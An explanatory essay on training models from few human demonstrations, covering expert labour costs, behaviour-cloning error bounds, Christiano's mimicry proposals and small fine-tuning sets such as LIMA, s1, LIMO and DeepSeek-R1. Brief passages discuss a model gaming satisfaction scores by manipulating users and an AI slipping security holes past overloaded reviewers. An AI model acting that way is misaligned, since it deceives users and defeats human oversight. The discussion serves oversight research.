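# Learning hard tasks from few human demonstrations, and amplification as a source of more

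## Why hard tasks have few human demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model to do what a demonstrator would do. The demonstrator is usually a person, such as a radiologist who outlines tumours on scans, a driver whose car records the steering, or a programmer who logs each command while fixing a bug. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches what the person did. This works well when people can supply many examples, as they can with labels for photographs. It gets harder with tasks that take a skilled person days or weeks, because nobody has time to do such a task a thousand times.

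A demonstration is an example of a task done well, such as an answer, a worked solution or a sequence of actions. The student is the model that copies it, and the overseer is the person, with or without AI help, whose examples or judgments train the student. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the student learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation the demonstrator faced. With language models, developers mostly use supervised fine-tuning, in which they take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on example inputs and outputs.

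Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to copy. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model working from a list of criteria, or a checker, which is a program or rule that decides whether an answer is right without anyone reading it.

On hard tasks, a model often needs demonstrations even when a good checker can score its attempts. Barber and Denain explain why in an industry survey for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. Common reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at one task, so if every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, before training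 on a task. Supervised fine-tuning can use a single good run, and human-verified runs are called "gold trajectories". A model that never succeeds at a task therefore needs either an easier way to start learning it or a demonstration.

### Where a training signal can come from

Every training method needs a way to distinguish good behaviour from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by what could provide one.

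An algorithmic signal comes from a program. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer can score millions of games without a person judging them. For some textbook problems, such as operations on data structures, a program can also generate correct examples for the student to copy.

Most useful tasks have no such program, so people supply the signal instead. They label an image, steer a robot by remote control, or judge whether a car drives "well", a standard nobody has managed to write down as a rule.

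For other tasks, which the three authors call "beyond human", even people cannot provide the training signal. Examples include setting economic policy, advancing the scientific frontier, designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform such a task or take in enough of the relevant information to judge someone else's attempt. Results do arrive eventually, such as whether an economy grew, but a learner that waits several years for each piece of feedback learns very slowly.

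Developers who lack the right signal tend to substitute one they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. The two go together at first, but a model trained hard to raise satisfaction scores may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The lack of good examples is therefore a safety problem as well as a limit on what a model can learn.

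### Too little time or too little skill

A developer can lack demonstrations of a task for two reasons. The overseer may be able to do the task but not have time to do it often enough, like an experienced engineer who needs two weeks to audit a large program for security holes. Or the overseer may be unable to do the task however long they spend, like someone asked for a proof that no mathematician has found. These shortages of time and skill are easy to confuse because both leave the developer without training data. Money helps with a shortage of time, but it may not help with a shortage of skill, because there may be nobody to hire who can do the task.

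Researchers often test a method of supervision by hiring a more expert person to supply better labels than those used in training. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024), who had earlier worked on the supervision of AI systems at OpenAI, pointed out that this stops working when no better expert can be hired. He also claimed that judging work is easier than producing it. If so, people can judge some work that they could not have produced, and a student model trained on their judgments could perform better than their demonstrations.

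The claim is plausible, since most people can check a filled-in crossword faster than they can solve one. Leike's own evidence on harder material was weak. He and his colleagues asked people to tell faulty code from sound code, and gave some of them a model trained to point out bugs. Those with the model did better on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

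Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper, thinks researchers have concentrated on the wrong one of the two shortages. His essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* is about scalable oversight, the search for ways to tell whether an AI's action is good even when the AI is very capable. He thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a human would understand after enough work, rather than the case people usually picture, an action too subtle for any human to understand. Somebody must oversee all of these actions, so the developer can budget only a tiny fraction of what the whole project could spend for each one.

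A reply under the essay gives the example of an AI that adds a feature to a program and submits the change for approval. The reviewer must rate the change and decide whether it plants a security hole, which requires understanding parts of the existing program, the tests the AI wrote and the purpose of the request. A competent engineer can do that for one submission, but doing it properly for ten thousand is much harder.

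Shlegeris gives a further reason, based on his expectation that much of the danger from AI will come from early powerful systems that are not far above human ability. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape notice if the project spent its entire budget on checking it, but quite plausible that it would on the budget a developer would actually set. He grants that this distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions.

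His essay is about judging rather than demonstrating, but its argument also applies to demonstrations, and more strongly if doing a task usually takes longer than reviewing it. Tasks that people can do slowly also suit experiments better than tasks nobody can do, because researchers can produce a few correct answers themselves and check whether a method that takes less human time reproduces them.

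Some of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues place beyond human scale are too big for one person rather than too difficult for anyone. If an overseer can split such a task into pieces that people can manage, demonstrations of it are limited by people's time rather than their skill. Iterated amplification, the method that the 2018 paper proposed, is based on the hope that tasks can be split this way.

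### What a thousand demonstrations cost

If a task takes an expert 16 hours, or two working days, a thousand demonstrations take 16,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is eight person-years, not counting failed attempts, checking or second opinions.

Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train AI models, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The advertised rate for attorneys looks like the top of the market. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, puts average pay at $111 an hour at Mercor, which hires out experts to AI laboratories, with lawyers at $60 to $150 and doctors at $110 to $250.

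At $111 an hour, the thousand demonstrations cost about $1.8 million in pay; at $400, they cost $6.4 million. A university group could not afford this, but it is not a large sum for a leading laboratory. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, so the cheaper data set would cost less than half of one day's payroll.

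The shortage of expert time therefore doesn't rule out a thousand demonstrations of one two-day task. It becomes a problem when a developer wants that many for each of a hundred such tasks, which would take 800 person-years, or when the task is longer. A thousand demonstrations of a year-long project would take a thousand person-years and, at Mercor's average rate, cost about $220 million. Methods that need far more examples are impractical even for short tasks. The students in the 2018 experiments, which started with no prior training, needed tens of millions of examples to learn simple algorithms directly. Christiano and colleagues call that number prohibitive if an outside expert had to supply the examples.

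Supply also limits the number of demonstrations. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's chief executive says AI labs want three to four times what the company can deliver, though he has an interest in describing his product as scarce. The people Barber and Denain interviewed complained less about finding experts than about managing them and checking their work. One worry was how to make sure contractors weren't using language models to do the work, since the buyer would then be paying expert rates for output it could have generated itself.

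Most of these wages also don't pay for long demonstrations. According to the Swedish account, the experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct the model's answer. Barber and Denain report that a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. That price covers an instruction and a grader, but may not include a worked solution. At $111 an hour, the labour for one two-day demonstration of 16 hours would cost $1,776, nearly as much as a task at the top of the usual range.

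In collections of professional work, examples quickly become scarcer as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, which experts made for testing models rather than training them. The average task takes a professional 8.63 hours and has a value of $391, but a few very long tasks, the longest of which takes 605 hours, raise the average time. Half of the tasks take four hours or less, and three quarters take no more than eight.

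A similar gap appears at METR, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. Its January 2026 report, "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, 2026), used 228 tasks, 31 of which METR expected to take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and used estimates for the rest. The previous version had 14 long tasks, 6 of them with measured times, so the number of long tasks more than doubled while the number with measured times fell by one. When it lacks a reliable human time, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

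This evidence is indirect, because METR doesn't attribute the missing times to cost and a measured time is not a training example. Still, METR needs only a few successful human attempts at each task, while training sets require hundreds or thousands.

Robotics has the same problem, since a person must steer the robot through every demonstration. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026), a proposal for producing robot data automatically, estimates that the labour for one usable hour of remote-controlled demonstration costs about $290 in North America, with a plausible range of $190 to $520, and reports a quote of $117 in China. It calculated the North American figure with an AI model. Buying more demonstrations may not help. In *Beyond Policy Patches* (2026), a robot learning to insert a peg with two arms failed every test, whether it had 50 human demonstrations or 300.

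### Making scarce judgments go further

Christiano discussed the expense of human input in an early essay, *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital. His example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Such a system is commonly trained to copy human answers to a collection of questions. He objects that this treats every answer unlike the human one as worthless, even if it is good. The system also won't learn to give better answers than people do to questions it finds easy, or to admit that it doesn't know something any person would know. And once real users begin to reply, it receives messages unlike any question in the collection, such as detailed complaints about its mistakes.

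Scoring the system's own answers avoids these faults but takes more human work. Developers can reuse one collection of human answers to train any number of models, but scores apply only to the answers that one model gave. As that model changes, it gives new answers, and people have to score those too.

Christiano mainly suggests training a second model, an evaluator, to predict people's ratings and do most of the rating. He leaves open whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several answers, but sees an advantage in comparisons because they don't depend on a scale that someone must reset as the system improves and the old standard for "good" becomes too generous. He also recommends established research on active learning, in which people label only the cases likely to teach the system most, and semi-supervised learning, which combines a small number of labels with a larger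 amount of unlabelled data.

The essay reports no experiments, but the learned evaluator it suggests is now the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard step in training chatbots. For two-day tasks, active learning could save an expert time by selecting which fifty problems out of a thousand are worth solving by hand. An evaluator saves time only where people can judge finished work faster than they can produce it. If they cannot judge it at all, they cannot give the evaluator reliable judgments to learn from.

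Shlegeris also suggested that if larger models learn more from each label, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels than they do today and spend far more on each. He didn't claim to know whether larger models do learn more from each label, and he asked for research on the trade-off. One reader pointed him to a paper in which larger reinforcement learning models were more sample-efficient, though in a setting with several interacting agents.

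He also separates throughput, the number of labels a budget buys, from latency, the wait before they arrive. For demonstrations, hiring more experts raises throughput but does not reduce latency. If a project takes one person a year, the first complete demonstration arrives after a year, however many people start on the same day.

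## What a student can learn by copying an expert

Suppose a developer uses behaviour cloning to teach a student to drive a lap of a track. The expert drives several laps while a computer logs each situation (what the camera shows) and the expert's action (how far they turned the wheel). Each lap gives one trajectory, an ordered list of these pairs, and the number of steps in the list is the horizon, H. The developer then splits the trajectories into separate pairs and treats them as an ordinary prediction problem, training the student to match the expert's logged actions as closely as possible. After training, the student drives alone, and each action it takes affects the situation it meets next.

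The student learns only from a record of what the expert did, without a score, and the expert need not be good at the task. For example, if a driver brakes too late at every corner, a student that fits the driving log well will also brake too late.

The crudest way to measure the fit is to count the steps at which the student would have acted differently from the expert. Another measure, log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the expert's action. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so it is large when the student nearly rules out something the expert did. Developers train language models with log loss, where the "action" is the next piece of text.

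### How small errors add up

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell set out the standard objection to this method in 2010, and Foster, Block and Misra review it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Training measures the student's errors in situations that the expert reached, but a student that makes a mistake may reach situations that the expert never did. A good driver rarely has two wheels on the grass, so the log contains few examples of getting back onto the track. A student that drifts off may therefore make more mistakes and drift further.

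Suppose a task gives one point per step, and the student makes a mistake once in a thousand steps and, in the worst case, never recovers. It loses about 0.05 points on average on a task of 10 steps, and about 5 on a task of 100 steps. The task is ten times as long but the loss is a hundred times as large, because a longer task gives more chances for a first mistake and has more points left to lose after it. Ross and Bagnell showed that this worst case can occur even in an environment with only three possible situations. On this analysis, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the task's length.

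DAgger, a method that Ross and colleagues published in 2011, addresses the objection by letting the student drive during training while the expert records what they would have done at each step. The developer adds these labels to the training data, retrains the student and repeats the process, so the student gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The upper bound on the loss is then proportional to μH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can correct any slip with a small, fixed loss, the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task, H. If a single slip can wreck the car, μ may be as large as H, which makes the bound proportional to H² again.

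DAgger requires more work from the expert than behaviour cloning, which can use old logs. The expert must be available throughout training to label every step of every run, so 1,000 runs of 500 steps each require 500,000 labels. The labels may also be harder to give than demonstrations, because an engineer who labels a student's attempt to fix a bug must first work out what the student has done to the program, whereas they would remember their own changes. On tasks that take days, the developer is already short of expert time.

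### A bound that does not grow with the task

Foster and his co-authors found that much of the trouble came from the way of measuring fit. For a student trained with log loss, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Π is the set of policies that the student could end up with, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. |Π| is the number of policies in the set.
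- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the demonstrations happened to be unrepresentative.
- n is the number of complete expert trajectories, and log is the natural logarithm.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the student's behaviour and the expert's. To calculate it, take every possible trajectory, find the square root of its probability under each of the two, square the difference, and add up the results. It is 0 if student and expert behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same trajectory.

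The proof assumes that Π is finite and contains the expert's policy, that the expert produced the n trajectories in the environment where the student will work, and that training finds the policy in Π with the lowest log loss. If log(|Π|/δ) is 1,000 and n is 10,000, then D² is at most 2 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.2.

A second theorem uses this distance to bound the lost reward. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and R is the highest total reward a run can earn, the student falls short of the expert by at most 4R × D². In the example this bound is 0.8R, which is weak because it allows the student to lose 80% of the available reward. Lowering the bound to 10% of R would take 80,000 demonstrations, which would cost $142 million for a two-day task at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour.

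Neither formula contains H because the proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Either the student agrees with the expert at every step and loses nothing, or it departs from the expert somewhere and loses at most R. Both pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the student or the expert is choosing the actions. Low log loss keeps that chance small, and the calculation already counts a single departure as a loss of the full R, so later mistakes can't increase the total. Ross and Bagnell's result still holds for students trained to minimise the number of wrong steps.

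The guaranteed loss can still grow with the length of the task. If every step earns a point, R grows with H, and so does the loss. If the student has a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with H too, although most modern students, including language models, use the same weights at every step. This guarantee is also for an expert who never varies, and people often do. For an expert who varies, the guaranteed loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

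Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, including DAgger, can improve on their result for every set of policies, even when a single mistake does little harm. DAgger still has an advantage when the student learns a separate rule for each step, and it may have one in practice where the assumptions fail. They also lengthened the tasks for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, the student fell no further behind the expert on longer tasks, after adjusting for the larger total reward. Simplified tests on language generation gave mostly similar results, though the pattern was less clear.

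The formula is more useful for showing how errors scale than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. At δ = 1%, a value of 1,000 for log(|Π|/δ) means that about 1,436 bits are enough to specify the student's behaviour. Counting every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit weights would raise the requirement to more than a hundred billion demonstrations. The paper has subtler versions for infinite sets of policies, and for one family of linear models the number of features replaces log |Π|.

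The guarantee is also only relative to the expert, so a student that meets it perfectly is no better than the person it copied. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that Π contains the expert. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to students that cannot represent the expert exactly, but leave a thorough study of that case to others.

### When the student cannot match the expert

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, another early essay by Paul Christiano, considers one such student, a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. The appeal is safety, since a perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do" and so would not plot to seize power unless its user would. Christiano thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, but real systems will be better than people at some things and worse at others, and an imperfect copycat may not be safe or useful.

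In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures of resemblance, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person sometimes knocks the pile over but never stacks the blocks that slowly. Squared Hellinger distance, for example, is about 1.55 for a robot that always fails and 2, the maximum, for one that always succeeds slowly.

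Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game. Christiano imagines using a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. A classifier learns to tell the human's play from the student's, and the student trains to be classified as human. If the human sometimes collects a star that the student can't learn to collect, the classifier may learn to label whoever collects stars as human. The student then keeps trying to collect stars and scores badly, although it could have matched the human's score in other ways. In both cases, training pushes the student towards whatever looks human, even when that has little to do with doing the task well.

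A developer could avoid this by scoring the student's results instead of its resemblance to the expert. Christiano calls that a sensible fallback, but he wanted to avoid some of the problems with training a system to maximise a score. His alternative, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the expert change how they perform the task.

The proposal involves Hugh, the human expert; Arthur, the student; and Eva, a second model that sees their work and guesses who did which. Arthur trains to pass as Hugh, while Hugh tries to pass as Arthur but must always complete the task. Hugh would find that Eva can identify him when he stacks the blocks in three seconds, so he would slow down to ten, giving Arthur a success it could copy. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars and look for other ways to score, and Eva would train again on the new games.

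Christiano's argument that this can work assumes that Eva can tell a completed task from a failed one. Hugh always completes the task, so if Arthur keeps failing, Eva can tell them apart, and both Hugh and Arthur have a reason to change. They get stuck only if Eva can divide the successful methods into those she attributes to Hugh, which Arthur can't use, and those she attributes to Arthur, which Hugh can't use. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the scheme can't teach Arthur to move at all.

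Hugh also has to understand what distinguishes him from the machine, and may need AI tools to imitate it convincingly. When demonstrations are scarce, the worst problem is that each round may make the previous ones obsolete. Christiano expects strong learners to need few rounds, because they could anticipate how the game would develop, but he reports no experiments. He observes that researchers already meet their systems halfway informally, by choosing tasks and techniques that the systems can copy.

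He also disagrees with the common view that imitation cannot exceed human level. An expert can use AI help while demonstrating, so the student may copy work that no unaided person could do. Iterated amplification builds on the same idea. Christiano suspected that such a system could make full use of whatever AI abilities were available, but called this a big open question.

### What more demonstrations bought

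In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) measured how well small models perform by copying alone as the number of demonstrations grows. The experts were large language models, which could give far more demonstrations than people would have had time for. The researchers kept only the successful runs. The students had 5, 10 or 50 million weights, which is tiny for language models, and started from random values, so they learned both the task and the language entirely from the demonstrations. The researchers trained them with log loss on a series of datasets, each roughly twice the size of the last.

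The students worked in three text environments. Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements, such as making tools and finding a diamond. In WebShop, the student must search a simulated store of 1,000 products and buy one that fits a request. In Alfworld-Dialogue, the student does household chores with part of the instruction missing and must ask questions to find out, for example, where an object should go.

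| Environment and measure | Smallest set | Largest set | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements out of 22 | 3.10–3.53 | 8.61–8.74 (85,074 decisions) | 12 |
| WebShop, tasks completed | 0.8–3.4% | 49.6–58.0% (42,579 decisions) | 70% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue, tasks completed | 3.7–9.7% | 41.0–67.2% (63,379 decisions) | 67.9% |

Across the three sizes of student, between 1,200 and 2,200 recorded decisions were enough for some initial success. At the average length of the Crafter runs, 2,200 decisions would fill only about ten games.

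More data helped unevenly. In Alfworld-Dialogue, the middle-sized student completed 5.2% of tasks with the smallest set and only 7.5% with 8,020 decisions, but 67.2% with about eight times as many. A developer who stopped at 8,020 would have had little reason to expect the jump. Larger students weren't reliably better. On the full Alfworld-Dialogue set, the largest completed 41.0% of tasks, less than the smallest at 51.5%. In Crafter, student size made almost no difference.

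No student outperformed its expert through imitation alone. The best Alfworld-Dialogue student came within one task of its expert, scoring 67.2% on 134 test tasks to the expert's 67.9%. In Crafter, all three students fell well short of expert performance. A separate Crafter student, which saw the screen instead of a written description, copied about 4.4 million decisions, some fifty times as many as the text students, and still averaged only 8.96 achievements. It had a different expert and a harder input, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of more data. The students that did outperform their experts had gone on to train with reinforcement learning.

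Students that start with no knowledge of language use human demonstrations inefficiently. These tasks are easy compared with two-day professional work, and the WebShop demonstrations average only about five decisions each. But a person who took ten seconds over each decision would need 176 hours to produce the full Alfworld-Dialogue set.

### Copying someone who is still learning

A person who spends a year on a project understands it far better at the end than at the start, and their later work depends on what they learned earlier. AI safety researchers disagree about whether imitation alone could give a student this ability to keep learning.

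Sceptics point out that a student's weights stop changing when training ends, whereas a person's brain keeps changing. After that, anything new must fit into the text in front of the student and the temporary values it computes from that text. To imitate a learner, the student would have to simulate a second learning system in those temporary values, over what might be millions of steps. In the sceptics' thought experiment, a student is trained on the full record of a chess program improving by playing itself, from beginner to a grandmaster's rating of 2500. They expect the student to stay near 2500, although the program could have gone on to 3500, far above any human player.

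In another thought experiment, the sceptics imagine a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject. Each chapter depends on concepts from earlier ones. The model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many new ideas it can build on one another before producing its next word. The sceptics predict that it could not go beyond the textbooks, but nobody has run the experiment.

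Defenders of imitation reply that the model can write notes. Every word it writes becomes input for the next step, so its first layers can use a conclusion that its last layers have already reached. The chain of reasoning can therefore grow as long as the text allows. Sceptics think that, with its weights unchanged, the model could not make sense of the notes any more than it could of the textbooks.

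Some defenders accept that notes may not be enough. They suggest a student whose weights change while it works, trained to learn in the same way as the person it copies. Under the leading sceptical argument, this could work in principle if somebody can first define a family of learning methods that includes the human one.

There is little experimental evidence. Several groups have trained models on records of reinforcement learning agents improving at a task, and some of these students improve faster than their teachers did. But a student trained on the whole record may simply have learned the good strategies from the end of it. A fairer test would end the record while the teacher was still mediocre and check whether the student went on to find better strategies. In one informal trial, a small network that had copied 50 steps of a standard method for choosing between slot machines kept learning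 until step 100. That method is a short formula, so it is much easier to copy than a human learner.

The dispute matters less for a two-day programming task, since a model that has read billions of lines of code may not need to learn much to complete it. For a year-long project, a developer might have to add another process to update the student's weights as it works, and the argument that imitation is safe would then no longer cover everything the student does. For example, if a student learned Pac-Man from people who never eat the ghosts, and the developer then trained it further to maximise the score, it would probably start eating them.

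## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on about a thousand worked solutions

Unlike the students in the text games, most language models are pretrained before they learn to copy demonstrations. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages and books, which include many worked problems. Some researchers infer that a pretrained model can already do more than its ordinary answers suggest, and that a few demonstrations are enough to bring out that ability. This is called the elicitation hypothesis. If it holds for a hard task, a thousand demonstrations may be enough.

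In Foster and colleagues' bound for imitation learning, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies the student could end up with. If pretraining has left only a few likely ways of answering, a small set of demonstrations might be enough to choose between them, although the theorem doesn't model pretraining.

### LIMA and the style of an answer

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a pretrained model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 of these from websites where people answer questions, explain how to do things or write stories. They wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from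 an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowd workers then compared the student's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated the student's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer the student to a copy of LLaMA trained on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample conversations to its training data greatly improved the student's ability to hold a conversation.

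This is good evidence about style, but the prompts asked for things like travel plans and parenting advice, which aren't hard tasks in the sense used here. *LIMA*'s claim also looks too strong for tasks with right answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples of the tested task, such as school mathematics. The second did far better. The task examples conveyed more than a general answering style, though they may still have brought out an ability the model already had.

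### Competition mathematics from a thousand solutions

In early 2025, two groups tried the same approach on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights that could already follow instructions. Each training example contained a problem, a reasoning trace (the written steps leading to an answer) and the answer.

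In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematical. They removed badly formatted ones and any that the student or a smaller version of it could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. After 26 minutes of training on 16 processors, the student's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain.

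A trick called budget forcing raised the score to 56.7%. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software suppresses the stop signal and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often finds a mistake. The gain levels off after about six interventions, and more can send the model into a loop.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) cut a pool of tens of millions of problems down to 817. It discarded problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that even much stronger models often failed. Fine-tuning on worked solutions to these problems raised the student's score on the same AIME from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning the same starting model on 114,000 solutions from another collection gave 50.2%, and on 100,000 solutions from a third gave 6.5%, worse than no fine-tuning.

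Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5 on their 817 examples. This older model has the same size and design, but its pretraining included less high-quality mathematical material, and it reached only 10.0%. They take this as support for the elicitation hypothesis, which holds that examples can only bring out what a model learned in pretraining. But a model that knows more mathematics would also learn more from new examples, so the result doesn't rule out that the examples taught the model something new.

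The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, and scores depend on how researchers run the test. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, reran it with eight attempts at each problem. The starting model scored 14.6%, the s1 student 35.8% and the LIMO student 53.8%. They suggest that some published scores are higher because they come from a single run. Gains over the starting model changed less than the scores did. The s1 student gained 21 points in the rerun, compared with the 23 that Muennighoff and colleagues reported without budget forcing.

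### Who wrote the reasoning traces

The traces in s1 were all written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, rather than by people. The model fine-tuned on them came close to Gemini's AIME score of 60.0% but did not exceed it. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the traces correct, and the researchers kept the rest because they cared more about the reasoning process than the answers.

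Which model wrote the traces made a large difference. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a later version, s1.1, for which the group replaced Gemini's traces with ones from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the rerun by Sun and colleagues, s1.1 scored 56.3%, about 20 points more than s1.

LIMO's solutions came from sources including official answers, human experts, DeepSeek-R1 and other models. The researchers dropped those with wrong answers and chose the best of the rest, so the 57.1% can't be credited to human demonstrations. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 old AIME problems with solutions written entirely by DeepSeek-R1. It scored 51.5%, so a model's solutions were enough for most of the gain.

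These experiments therefore show that a few examples can be enough, but not that a few human examples can. Ordinary human solutions may be worse training data because, as *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues, they often leave out the steps where the solver reconsiders or checks the work. Ye and colleagues found that such steps matter. They sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality, and models trained on the best level, which was detailed and full of self-checks, scored about 15 points higher on the AIME than those trained on the worst, which mostly listed bare steps.

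People could write the longer kind of solution. The mathematical traces in a later training set for DeepSeek-R1 average 6,094 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 4,600 English words. At 40 words a minute, typing a thousand such traces would take about 1,900 hours and cost about $210,000 at Mercor's average rate. Solving the problems would take more time. For mathematics at this level, the harder part may be getting experts to record every false start.

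### DeepSeek-R1 with and without a starting set

DeepSeek first tried to do without demonstrations. It took a large pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and a checker compared the answers with a known one or ran the program the model had written. Training favours an attempt according to its advantage:

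advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. (This example leaves out a separate reward for using the right format.) This method also depends on some initial success.

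The model started with enough ability to learn from its own attempts. Over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, well above the average human contestant's score. Its traces also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach that nobody had demonstrated.

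R1-Zero did have human examples in its pretraining data, which included a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this let the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. They also found that some of the web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the pretrained model may have learned indirectly from those models.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore fine-tuned the pretrained model on several thousand "cold start" traces before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote the original traces, and software kept those that were readable and had correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say the main purpose was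 to make the product pleasant to use. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says the traces were also used because they make the early phase of reinforcement learning more stable.

On a test of following instructions, the model fine-tuned on the cold start set scored 71.7%, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero. On the AIME it scored 59.0%, 19 points below R1-Zero. The finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8% after more training, mostly reinforcement learning. Human editing of the cold start set helped the model follow instructions and write more readably, but wasn't necessary for it to become good at mathematics.

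The pretrained model started at 15.6%, so reaching 59.0% with a few thousand examples closed about 70% of the gap to R1-Zero, much as the small sets did for Qwen. But those examples existed only because R1-Zero had already made millions of attempts. The DeepSeek-R1 traces in s1.1 and LIMO likewise depend on a model that learned from problems with known answers and a checker.

### Which problems a small set unlocks

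An average score may not show which problems a model has learned to solve. Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME into four tiers by how well existing models did on them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to other problems, varying the number of solutions from 100 to 20,000. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for the resulting models and for two models trained by other groups.

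| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0 |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0 |
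| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 100 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

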